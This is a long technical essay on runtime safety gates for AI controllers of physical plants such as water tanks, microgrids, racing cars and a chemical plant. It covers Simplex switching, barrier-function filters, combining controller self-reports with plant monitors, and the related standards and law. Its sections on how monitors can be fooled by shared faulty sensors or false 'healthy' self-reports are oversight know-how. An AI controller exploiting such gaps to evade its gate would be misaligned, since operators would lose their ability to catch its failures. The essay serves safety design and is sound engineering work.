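A plant can be within its limits now and still be certain to exceed them. If the narrow tank is at 9.5 m with the valve fully open and nobody drawing water, the level will rise another 60 cm even if the valve starts closing immediately, so the tank will overflow whatever any controller does. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that satisfy the limits now from the smaller set of states that can satisfy them indefinitely. The gate has to keep the plant inside the smaller set.

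The fallback controller needs the same scrutiny, and the rule used so far fails. It sets the inflow to 5 + (8 − level), so at 10 m it still lets in 3 cubic metres a minute, and the tank overflows on a night when the town draws less than that. Anyone can find this fault with simple arithmetic, and engineers can fix it by having the fallback close the valve above the takeover level. Engineers have no comparable way to be sure they have found every fault in a large neural network.

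A closed valve eventually leaves the town without water, so the gate also needs a lower takeover level, at which the fallback controller opens the valve. No such level exists when the hydrants are open, because water then leaves faster than the valve can supply it. Simplex can guarantee only what the fallback controller can physically achieve.

### Checking where a command could lead

A fixed takeover level applies regardless of the command. Above 8.6 m, the gate would reject a small, harmless adjustment as well as a command to open the valve fully. One refinement is a reachability check. It calculates every state the plant could reach under the proposed command, allowing for uncertainty, and rejects the command only if one of those states is unsafe.

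Suppose the narrow tank is at 9 m, the valve is letting in 3 cubic metres a minute and the AI controller commands 5. Over the next ten seconds the level can rise by less than 7 cm, and the water that enters while the valve then closes would add about as much again. The level can't exceed 9.15 m, so the command is safe. If the gauge may be off by 5 cm, the calculation starts from 9.05 m and the command is still safe.

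Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, tried this on a one-tenth-scale racing car. They trained four controllers, two by imitating recorded driving and two by trial and error. Twenty times a second, the gate calculated a chain of boxes containing every position the car could reach in the next second if it held the proposed steering angle. If a box touched a wall or a traffic cone, a simpler controller that steered towards gaps took over. The gate used any spare computing time to repeat the calculation in finer steps, which shrank the boxes and removed some false alarms.

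The car hit something in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs. More than half of the collisions happened at the highest speed with the two imitation-trained controllers, and the team eliminated these by making the gate check further ahead. The real car had no collisions in 80 runs.

However, the learned controllers drove the car for an average of only 9 to 26% of the time, depending on the controller and the settings. Most of the laboratory track was less than a metre wide, so the boxes kept touching the walls. The assumption of fixed steering made this worse, because a car that holds its turn will soon hit a wall. The clean record is therefore mostly due to the gap-following controller, which Musau and colleagues had not formally verified.

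### Changing a command as little as possible

The other main refinement replaces the switch with a safety filter. Instead of choosing between two controllers, the filter finds the safe command closest to the one the AI controller proposed. To decide which commands are safe, many filters use the control barrier condition, which Hobbs and colleagues write as

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The symbols have the following meanings:

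- x is the state of the plant, such as the water level.
- u is the command, here the inflow.
- h(x) is the barrier function, which measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside.
- f describes how the plant changes when the command is zero, and L_f h(x) is the resulting rate of change of the margin.
- g describes how the command acts on the plant, so L_g h(x) u is the rate at which the command changes the margin.
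- α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and increases with it. It sets how fast the margin may shrink.

The margin is allowed to shrink quickly when it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as the plant approaches the edge, and it must not shrink at all at the edge.

For the town's tank, the margin is h = 10 − level. The town's draw increases it by draw/50 metres a minute, and the inflow reduces it by inflow/50. If α(h) is 0.1h, so that the margin may shrink by at most a tenth of its size per minute, the condition becomes

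draw/50 − inflow/50 + 0.1 × (10 − level) ≥ 0,

or, rearranged,

inflow ≤ draw + 5 × (10 − level).

When the water is at 9 m and the town is drawing 5, the highest safe inflow is 10. The filter reduces the AI controller's command of 12 to 10, and would leave a command of 8 unchanged. This is the same cap as in the "modify" row of the earlier table of gate actions. The cap falls to 7.5 at 9.5 m and to 5 at 10 m, where it equals the town's draw, so the water rises gradually towards the limit without crossing it.

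That cap relied on knowing the town's draw, but the outlet meter had failed that morning. A robust version of the condition must hold for every possible draw. The worst case is no draw, which lowers the cap at 9 m from 10 to 5. The filter can therefore respond to the missing meter without a report from the AI controller, provided that its designers gave it the meter's status and a worst case to assume.

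A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With a draw of 5, the filter starts to restrict a fully open valve at 8 m when α is 0.1h and at 9.6 m when α is 0.5h. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a choice between a gradual response that starts early and an abrupt one close to the edge. Filters are smoother than Simplex switches, which can flip back and forth and wear out equipment.

If the slow valve takes a minute to respond, the command has no immediate effect on how fast the level is changing, so L_g h(x) is zero and the condition does not restrict the command. The remedy is to reduce the margin by the rise that would still occur while the valve closed. In the narrow tank, that rise is 60 cm when the valve is fully open and only 7 cm when it is letting in 5 cubic metres a minute.

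Finding a good barrier function is harder than applying one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies finding the function as the main difficulty, because it must describe a set of states within which the plant's limited actuators can always keep the plant. The tank's barrier took one line, but real equipment soon needs more.

### A test on a microgrid

Damare, Roy and colleagues, in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, needed a barrier function with 92 terms to control the voltage of one solar installation. They used an industry-standard power-system simulator to model a microgrid, a small local power network, which also had a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network set the solar inverter's voltage. The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional rule that adjusts voltage in proportion to the load. The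 voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts.

The gate used the barrier function to decide when to switch controllers. Every 3.2 milliseconds, it estimated the function's value one step later from its present value and rates of change, then subtracted the largest error the estimate could contain. The droop controller took over if the result was zero or less, or if the plant was too close to its operating limits for the error estimate to be valid. This calculation takes much less computation than working out a full set of reachable states.

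To test whether the gate was too cautious, the team replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. On average over 100 runs, the gate switched after 127.4 steps. Without it, the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2 steps, about 9 milliseconds later.

The trained network performed well enough to justify keeping it as the controller. It brought the voltage to its target in 84 milliseconds on average, against 116 for the droop controller, and kept it closer to the target afterwards. The gate never intervened in those 100 runs, so the team searched for failures with an algorithm that nudges the plant's state towards situations the network handles badly. From 100,000 starting states, it found five that led the network to break the voltage limit. With the gate in place, all five runs stayed safe.

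Five cases are few, but they were failures of the kind that a controller is unlikely to report, since the network behaved safely on very similar inputs. The test is less informative about messy plants, because Damare and colleagues left noise and other uncertainty in the plant's behaviour to future work and kept the battery from switching between charging and discharging during a run. The existing safety functions in working plants such as Fadhili apply a simpler form of the same principle.

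### Learning from rejected commands

In the original Simplex design, when the advanced controller made a dangerous mistake, a fallback controller took over until someone switched back by hand. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added rules for switching back automatically and a module that retrains the advanced controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in charge. During that time the network keeps proposing commands, which are not carried out, and the module penalises those that the gate would have rejected.

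One test of the idea used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among twelve obstacles. Before retraining, the network proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of 1,000 test runs without the gate. After about 71,000 retraining updates, it did so in 8, and the rover reached the target in 970 runs, up from 865. Another three million samples of ordinary training helped less, probably because the retraining concentrated on places where the rover got into trouble.

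The second test was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The controller can stop the insulin but can't take any back. The fallback controller turns the pump off, so it has to act before the dose is too large. The team deliberately undertrained the network, and without the gate it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates it never did.

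A further pendulum-balancing experiment showed that a gate can spoil the training of the controller behind it. In one version, whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable action, the gate substituted a safe one and the network learned only from the substitute. When the network was later tested without substitutions, it proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. When the training penalised the rejected action instead, the number fell to zero. Phan and colleagues found the same pattern with two learning algorithms. An AI controller that trains behind a gate therefore needs a record of its rejected commands, or it may come to depend on the gate.

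### Doing without a verified fallback

For a complicated plant, writing a fallback controller that provably works everywhere may be as hard as verifying the AI. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for such a controller by having the gate check each escape plan at runtime.

Suppose the AI controller for the tank commands an inflow of 15. The fallback controller, which nobody has verified, adds a plan to close the valve afterwards. The gate simulates ten seconds of the AI's command followed by a minute of closing. If the water stays below 10 m and the plan ends with the valve shut, the gate carries out the first ten seconds and stores the rest. In the next cycle, the two controllers make a new proposal. If it fails the check, or the calculation takes too long, the gate carries out the stored plan,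 which it has already checked. The plant stays safe even if both controllers produce nonsense, as long as the first stored plan was sound and the gate's checks are correct.

The team tested this on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. The gate was set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, and with it the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the minimum separation was 5,342 feet with the networks alone and 1,600 feet with the gate, so the gate caused much smaller detours. With fifteen aircraft, the closest pair in the gated version passed at 1,500.5 feet.

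Half a foot is a comfortable margin only if the gate's model matches the aircraft exactly. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like conventional control theory, needs an accurate model. In a separate test with seven robots, they allowed for sensor errors and disturbances by computing sets of possible positions, which took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

### Bad readings and worn valves

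All these proofs assume that the gate has a correct reading of the plant. When the tank's level sensor stuck at 7 m, a gate using the same sensor would have calculated that there was plenty of room and passed every command until the tank overflowed. Phan and colleagues assume that the gate has the plant's full state, and note that reconstructing missing parts from past readings is prone to error. A second level sensor of a different type would help, as would checking the measured level against the flows into and out of the tank.

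Designers must still decide what the system should do after it detects the bad sensor. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that stop a runtime assurance system from acting on failed or stale readings, and Auto GCAS does not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed. That makes sense with a pilot on board, but in an unattended waterworks it would leave the AI controller unsupervised and still receiving the same bad reading.

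The gate's model can also go out of date. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures may change how a plant behaves so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. The takeover level of 8.6 m assumed that the narrow tank's valve closes in 60 seconds. The cautious assumption of full flow leaves some slack, so if the valve wears and takes two minutes, the water stops just at the brim. If it takes three, the tank overflows by a wide margin, even though the gate switched when it should have. Engineers would have to time the valve regularly and update the rule. They would also have to repeat the design for each new plant, because the switching rule has to suit the particular system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes.

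### Too early or too late

A larger margin protects against bad readings and worn valves, but it takes control away from the AI more often. The gate on the narrow tank, at 8.6 m, leaves the AI controller only 60 cm above the setpoint to store water for the morning. On the racing car, the learned controllers did at most a quarter of the driving because of this caution.

Excessive caution can also make a plant less safe, because people switch off equipment that annoys them. During the development of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough for pilots to turn it off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. To find out what pilots would tolerate, the designers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. This led to the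 rule that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to recover.

Waiting that long means ignoring early evidence. On the morning when the outlet meter failed, a Simplex gate with a takeover level of 9.65 m would have kept passing the AI controller's commands for more than four and a half minutes. It would then have closed the valve in time to prevent an overflow. People who favour this kind of gate see no fault in the delay, since the gate would have passed the AI controller's wrong commands only while they did no harm.

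The answer works well for overflows, which have a clear limit and a quick remedy. It is weaker for damage that no limit describes. For example, a controller whose commands oscillate can wear out a valve while the water stays between its limits. The answer is also weaker for slow plants. With the five-minute inlet pipe, the gate has to take over at 8.15 m, only 15 cm above the setpoint, because so much water is already on its way. The engineers could accept an AI controller that is hardly ever in charge, or build a bigger tank. An earlier sign of trouble would be more useful here than in a plant that can stop in a minute.

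## The case for combining the controller's report with a plant monitor

A gate can act on an early warning without depending on it for safety. In the combined design, the plant monitor sets a limit by which the fallback controller must take over, whatever the AI controller reports. The self-report affects only how much earlier the takeover happens.

The controller's report and the plant monitor each make up for a weakness in the other. A plant monitor reacts only when a problem reaches the plant, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that a system may lose confidence in the assumptions behind its safety argument before it breaks any safety rule. A self-report can pass on that loss of confidence, but it can't act on the equipment. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve themselves, notes that failure prediction supplies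 warnings without enforcing any physical constraint.

### Four regions

*RADICS* (Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, 2021), from Johns Hopkins University, is an early version of this design. It adds a second monitor to a Simplex gate. The "black-box" monitor is a plant monitor, and the "white-box" monitor looks inside the AI controller to estimate how confident it is in its command. The gate divides the plant's possible states into four regions, shown here with levels for the town's tank.

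| Region | Who controls the plant | Level in the town's tank |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The AI controller | Below 9 m |
| Questionable | Depends on the AI controller's confidence | 9 to 9.65 m |
| Danger | The fallback controller | 9.65 to 10 m |
| Failed | Too late for either | Above 10 m |

The danger region begins where the fallback controller needs all the remaining room to bring the plant back. In the questionable region, higher confidence lets the AI controller go further before the gate switches, but never into the danger region. Wheatman and colleagues give no formula for this. A simple one for the tank, with confidence c between 0 and 1, would be

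takeover level = 9 + 0.65 × c.

On the morning when the outlet meter fails, the level is 9 m and rising by 14 cm a minute. If the missing data cuts the controller's confidence to 0.2, the gate switches at 9.13 m, after just under a minute. At full confidence it would switch at 9.65 m, after more than four and a half minutes.

The second monitor may be even more useful for deciding whether the gate should return control to the AI controller. While the fallback controller is in charge, a healthy plant is evidence that the fallback works but reveals little about the AI controller. RADICS therefore returns control in the questionable region only if the AI controller's confidence is very high.

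The first of the design's two preconditions is that no single decision can cause total failure. Otherwise, the fallback controller would have to be in charge all the time. Wheatman and colleagues think this precondition probably rules out self-driving cars. It would also rule out a circuit breaker that could energise a line while a crew is working on it.

The second precondition is a safe alternative to the AI controller. If nobody can prove one safe, Wheatman and colleagues would accept the plant's existing controller, and they argue that the combined system would then fail no more often than the plant does today. That seems too optimistic. Operators have judged the existing controller by the situations it normally handles, and an AI controller may hand over the plant in a much worse one. The tank's original fallback rule could have worked for years around 8 m without anyone noticing that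 it leaves the valve partly open near the top of the tank.

### A test on simulated traffic lights

Wheatman and colleagues tested RADICS on the traffic lights of a simulated two-by-two street grid with eight roads leading in. The fallback controller was a timer that cycled through the lights. The AI controller was a neural network trained for about a week on traffic of 500 vehicles an hour on each road. It handled that traffic about 10% better than the timer.

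The simulation began with 17 minutes of normal traffic. The flow on seven of the eight roads then dropped to 100 vehicles an hour for five minutes and returned to normal for the last 20. The network had not trained on this pattern, and without a gate the average speed nearly halved, even though fewer vehicles should have made the job easier.

The plant monitor measured the average speed of all vehicles. The gate switched to the timer if that speed fell below 4 m/s or if the white-box monitor predicted that it soon would. The gate then waited at least 60 seconds and returned control to the network only if both the measured and predicted speeds were above 5 m/s.

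| Average speed (m/s) | Normal traffic | Unusual traffic | Normal traffic again | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer alone | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
| Neural network alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| Network with plant monitor | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| Network with both monitors | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

With only the plant monitor, the gate kept switching between the timer and the network. The timer raised the speed, the gate returned control to the network, and the speed fell again. With both monitors, the gate switched to the timer earlier and stayed with it, because the predictions showed that the network would still do badly.

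Nearly three quarters of the overall gain from the second monitor came in the last 20 minutes, after the unusual traffic had ended, probably because there was less congestion left to clear. The warning still came too late to prevent all of the loss. During the unusual five minutes, traffic moved 0.84 m/s faster under the timer alone than under the full system.

The figures appear to come from a single run, with a network that the team describes as insufficiently trained. They are also weak evidence for self-reports, because the white-box monitor in this test never read the network's confidence. Every ten seconds, it used the recent vehicle arrival rate to simulate the next 100 seconds of traffic and returned the predicted average speed. An outside monitor with a traffic simulator and a copy of the network could have done the same.

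The test therefore supports early warning more than self-reporting. Wheatman and colleagues hope to build monitors that measure how closely a situation resembles the training data and how near the controller is to making a different decision, and these measurements would be self-reports in the full sense.

### The asymmetric rule

In RADICS, the gate may never be more lenient than the plant monitor's limit, however good the controller's report is, but a bad report may make it stricter.

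Suppose, for example, that the engineers let a "healthy" report raise the takeover level of the town's tank from 9.65 to 9.85 m, so that the AI controller could store more water. In the worst case, the level rises another 35 cm while the gate finishes its cycle and the valve closes, so the tank would need walls 10.2 m high. Its safety would also depend on the report being true, which the engineers added the plant monitor to avoid. If they want the extra 20 cm, they can fit a valve that closes in 20 seconds instead of 60.

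As with plain Simplex, engineers can retrain the AI controller without repeating the safety proof, because new confidence scores can't change the limit. If the new scores are too high, the gate loses its early warning, and if they are too low, the fallback controller takes over more often. Engineers would still have to check the whole system's performance. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends testing detection errors, response delays and the chances of recovery together whenever the controller, the monitor or the fallback changes.

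The rule also limits how much a self-report can help. On the tank with the five-minute inlet pipe, the plant monitor has to take over at 8.15 m, and no report can raise that level. Early warning therefore doesn't give the AI controller any more room there, even though it would be useful on such a slow plant.

A report is more useful where engineers would otherwise add a safety margin beyond the one their proof requires, because they don't fully trust the controller or their model of the plant. They can then apply the extra margin only when the controller reports trouble. A report can also help reduce damage that no limit covers, such as valve wear.

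### The cost of a false "healthy"

Suppose the AI controller's level sensor sticks at 7 m, as before, but the gate has a second sensor that works. The controller commands an inflow of 10 and reports "healthy". The gate lets the level rise to 9.65 m and then hands over to the fallback controller, which closes the valve. The handover happens later than it would have with an accurate report, but no water spills.

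The opposite mistake reduces performance. If the controller wrongly reports "unreliable" at 9 m, just before a real morning rush, the fallback controller takes over and the tank's level starts to fall by 20 cm a minute instead of 4.

A false "healthy" report does so little harm only while the plant monitor is right. Both layers can fail together if they share a faulty input. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes this danger for safety filters that use the same corrupted camera stream or map as the planner. The monitor's model of the plant can also be wrong, and then the extra margin matters a great deal.

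In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) tested this case with a simulated racing car. The AI controller had trained on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners, and the test used three tracks with sharp corners in both directions. A safety filter calculated how much clearance the car would have in its best escape manoeuvre, which was to brake while steering straight, fully left or fully right. The filter then changed the AI's command only as much as needed to keep that clearance from shrinking too fast.

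The confidence score set how much the filter let the clearance shrink in each step, from up to 8% at zero confidence to up to 55% at full confidence. Every setting in this range was safe according to the filter's model, so even full confidence could not take the car past the plant monitor's limit. The score came from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its inputs and does so badly when they are unlike its training data. It was trained on the AI controller's own observations, so its score is much closer to a self-report than the traffic simulation in RADICS is.

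Borquez and Fisac ran 60 laps with each filter at normal grip and 60 more on a slippery track without giving the filter any information about the change.

| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time (s) | Crashes, low grip | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 | 60 | No lap completed |
| Always strict (8%) | 0 | 31.4 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Always lenient (55%) | 0 | 30.4 | 10 | 31.9 |
| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 | 0 | 30.8 |

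The "always lenient" row shows the effect of a false "healthy" report, since a confidence score stuck at its maximum would produce the same filter. The mistake would have done no harm at normal grip, where the filter's model was correct. On the slippery track, there would have been ten crashes in 60 laps, and another two laps would have run out of time.

The benefit of using the score was modest by comparison. At normal grip, the car lapped 1.2 seconds (about 4%) faster than with the strict filter.

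The clean record on the slippery track also involved some luck, because the autoencoder could not detect grip. Its score fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low grip was also most dangerous there. A patch of oil on a gentle left-hand bend would have looked familiar, so the filter would have stayed permissive. Borquez and Fisac acknowledge that, beyond the filter's design conditions, the method helps only if confidence is low where the filter's model is wrong. They call the results preliminary.

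### Or's authorisation event

Or proposes a broader gate in which a self-report would be one piece of evidence among many. The basic unit is the authorisation event, which records the inputs and outcome of each gate decision, the observations so far and any fallback action. The runtime evidence in that record can include sensor health, uncertainty and signs that the inputs are unlike the training data, and a self-report would belong there too. A fuller version adds the time of each step and an audit trail so investigators can reconstruct the decision.

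The gate authorises a command only if every required check passes. The checks cover the meaning of the instruction, the reliability of the state estimate, physical feasibility, timing, site rules, the fallback and the audit record. Adding a check cannot increase the number of commands that pass, so any gate of this form follows the asymmetric rule.

The drawback is that false alarms accumulate across checks. If each of seven checks wrongly fails one good command in a hundred, and the errors are independent, the gate interrupts 6.8% of good commands. For a controller that acts every five minutes, that is about 20 interruptions a day. RADICS is less strict about low confidence, which has no effect while the plant is well inside the safe region.

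Or also shows how doubt can enter the physical check itself. The gate considers a set U of states that the plant might be in, given the evidence, and calculates the worst violation of any constraint c that the action a could cause:

q(a) = the largest value of c(a, s) for any state s in U.

It passes the action only if q(a) ≤ 0. When a sensor reading is old or doubtful, U grows, so q(a), the maximum over U, stays the same or rises.

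The warehouse robot from earlier, which needed 0.95 m to stop and had only 0.8 m of reliable clearance, illustrates this. Or calculates the first figure as

stopping distance = vτ + v² / (2a) + margin,

with a speed v of 1.2 m/s, a delay τ of 0.25 seconds, braking a of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m. The second figure is the measured clearance minus an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose the robot's map shows 1.1 m of free floor and the normal allowance is 0.1 m. That leaves 1 m, and the robot may go. If the controller reports that its map is out of date, the gate could raise the allowance to 0.3 m, which leaves 0.8 m, and refuse the command. A robot that has not yet set off could still go at 1 m/s, because it would then need only 0.76 m.

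In Or's example, only a check on the state estimate would stop the robot. An old map shows the aisle as clear, so the planner proposes a shortcut with high confidence. A filter for harmful instructions does not block an instruction to fetch a pallet, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the same map.

Safety engineers can place risk controls inside an AI system (intrinsic controls) or around it (extrinsic controls). Careful training and BCOOLER's internal margin are intrinsic, while a plant monitor is extrinsic. A self-report has elements of both, since the controller produces it and the gate acts on it. In Or's view, the final authority over physical action should include constraints that people can inspect and that lie outside the model. The asymmetric rule meets this requirement while still letting the gate use information from the controller.

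STATE16's founder and chief executive, Or, wrote the paper under the company's name. It is a literature review and reports no test of a gate. It does list findings that would weaken its argument, such as benchmarks in which a model's own confidence alone, or a low-level safety filter alone, consistently prevented silent failures.

### Gates on real equipment

Cooling systems have used both layers for years. Google's data centres combine the confidence filter that Gamble and Gao describe with a local check on every instruction. Luo and colleagues report that the building management system at BCOOLER's two sites ran its own safety checks and could modify an action before passing it to the chillers.

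BCOOLER's internal margin is also asymmetric. Disagreement among its ten networks could only tighten a limit, because a standard deviation can't be negative. In some cycles, BCOOLER favoured actions whose energy use was uncertain, in order to learn from them, though those actions still had to pass the constraint filter. This exploration makes BCOOLER a good candidate for an outside check.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Federico Nesti and colleagues built and measured a gate on real hardware, but the gate relied almost entirely on the state of the plant.

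Their first machine was a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Every 2 milliseconds, the gate combined the angles and speeds into an instability index, where 0 meant perfect balance and 1 was the edge of the region from which the fallback controller was guaranteed to recover. The fallback took over at 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network drove it towards instability, and the fallback brought it back.

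The second machine was a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. As it neared a wall or an obstacle, the gate limited it to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person approved a restart. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of it, the gate issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the neural network's speed commands, and the rover still reached the end of a 20 m corridor without a collision.

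The pendulum's gate also checked whether the neural network's latest command was fresh, and could switch to the fallback if the network missed its deadline. Freshness is a very simple signal of the controller's condition, and the check resembles the time limit that a Fieldbus valve block applies to an outside computer. The design would also let the gate read the network's internal activations, but Nesti and colleagues left estimating uncertainty and detecting unfamiliar inputs to future work.

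## The case for leaving the last word to people or conventional automation

After the gate on Federico Nesti's rover stopped it in front of an obstacle, a person had to approve the restart. Many engineers and regulators want a similar arrangement for AI controllers. The AI may run the plant from day to day, but an operator or a simpler piece of automation has final authority over its commands. The operator can use the AI's self-report as information, but the report cannot by itself pass or stop a command.

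Conventional automation includes interlocks, which are fixed rules that block or force an action under a set condition. An interlock wired to a float switch near the top of a tank starts to close the inlet valve within a second, even when the high water is harmless. An operator can telephone the fire brigade and ask whether the hydrants are open, but that takes minutes. Minutes are too long on a machine as fast as DIII-D, so only automation can have the last word there.

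### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and its eight partner agencies come close to this view. They advise owners of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. They give this advice for safety and because an AI system may miss the strict timing that control needs. Much of their other advice is about preparing the plant for AI failures.

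| Advice | What it could mean for the tank |
|---|---|
| Limit active AI control without a human in the loop | The AI controller proposes an inflow and an operator enters it |
| Know the states in which the AI gives wrong results, and how often it raises false alarms | Engineers know that the forecast fails without the outlet meter |
| Set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems | The fallback controller takes over once the forecast has missed the level by 20 cm |
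| Log AI decisions under an identity of their own | The record shows that the AI controller, and not the operator on shift, commanded an inflow of 12 |

The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT because they can invent plausible but false answers. The agencies also want owners to add the AI's failure states to their existing safety procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing it. Staff should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the feel of a vibrating pump. Vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can take inappropriate action, and the operator should control when its features are on.

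The guidance is voluntary. It specifies no format for a self-report, and a waterworks could follow all of it without the controller reporting on itself, since engineers can measure a forecast error of 20 cm from outside the controller. The agencies let each owner set the thresholds. This is reasonable because plants differ so much, but two sites could both follow the advice and revert to manual control at very different points. The agencies also write "limit" rather than "prohibit", so owners can still use direct AI control where they can justify it.

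### Why safety functions stay apart from control

Engineers were separating safety from control long before neural networks were used to control physical equipment. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. IEC 61508 is the general standard for it, and IEC 61511 applies to process plants such as refineries. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would arise without protection, then decide how reliable each safety function must be. Safety integrity levels rank this reliability from 1 to 4, and a level 2 function that acts on demand may fail on fewer than one in a hundred demands.

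This arithmetic assumes that the safeguard fails independently of the controller. Suppose the AI controller would overfill the tank once a year, and a separate high-level trip, which closes the valve, fails on one demand in a hundred. The tank then overflows about once a century. But suppose the trip shares the controller's level sensor, and faults in that sensor cause one in ten of the controller's dangerous mistakes. The trip can't prevent those overfills, so the tank overflows about once every nine years.

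IEC 61511 therefore requires enough separation between an ordinary control system and the safety system that the first cannot compromise the second, unless the control system also meets the standard. Engineers may still count the control system as a layer of protection, but they can credit it with reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most. The same limit would presumably apply to a self-report that runs in the control system. Even if the self-report caught 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes, engineers could count on it for only 90 in the safety case.

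The software part of IEC 61508 (2010 edition) lists artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

A separate safeguard still needs someone to look after it. In December 2005, at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a tank's level gauge stuck while the tank was filling with petrol, much like the sensor on the town's tank. An independent switch should have stopped the flow. According to *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), from the UK's safety and environment regulators, nobody had fitted the padlock needed to keep the switch's test lever in its working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

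Standards bodies have begun to address AI explicitly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance without setting requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and non-AI safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. Supporters of this view want the third arrangement.

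ISO and IEC are drafting requirements in a series numbered 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three uses, to apply alongside the existing functional-safety standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* gives examples, and the comment period on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. DIN's *Joint Working Group ISO/IEC JTC1/SC42* lists the group doing this work as shared between the AI committee and the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508, so the new requirements are more likely to extend the old separation than to abandon it.

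### Laws and sector rules

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must design these systems to keep logs automatically and to let people oversee, override and stop them.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, gives the delay as 16 months for such stand-alone uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products, whose new date is 2 August 2028. For machinery, the European Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, and they will also apply from 2 August 2028, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into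 force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

The amendment also changes which controllers the law covers. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation or performance optimisation, but it is one if its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI controller that fills the tank at the cheapest hours could therefore be a safety component if the fire brigade draws from the same tank.

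A self-report complicates the classification further because the amendment's preamble ties a safety function to the purpose the provider intends. A supplier who sells the report as protection against overflows gives it a safety purpose, but selling the same output as a maintenance aid may not. Suppliers could therefore have a reason to play down the safety role of their self-reports. The rule about dangerous failures limits their ability to avoid the classification this way, but only where a failure would endanger someone.

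Rules for power and nuclear plants deal mainly with who may act. In North America, the grid's reliability standards require certified system operators in the positions that keep the network stable in real time. US reactor rules have long allowed only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls, and other equipment that can affect the reactor's power may be used only with an operator's knowledge and consent. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly published non-binding principles for AI. None of these documents requires a self-report. An AI controller could advise a reactor operator under them, but a gate that let it move the controls because its self-report was favorable would face an immediate legal obstacle.

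### Four years of direct control at ENEOS

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has let an AI controller set valves directly for more than four years. The controller runs a distillation tower in Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, reports that operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed this task, but the company kept them where they worked well.

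Yokogawa and the plant's owner, then called JSR, started in August 2020 with a simulator, on which the AI learned by trial and error. Engineers then ran the trained model against past operating records to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Yokogawa (2022) describes a further check on live data, which included asking whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions. If engineers could not explain the model's behaviour, or its energy saving was unclear, they trained it further.

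For the next six months the AI only gave advice. Operators acted as the gate, reviewing each recommendation and typing the ones they accepted into the control system. They learned something about the model from every recommendation they rejected, without having to try it on the equipment.

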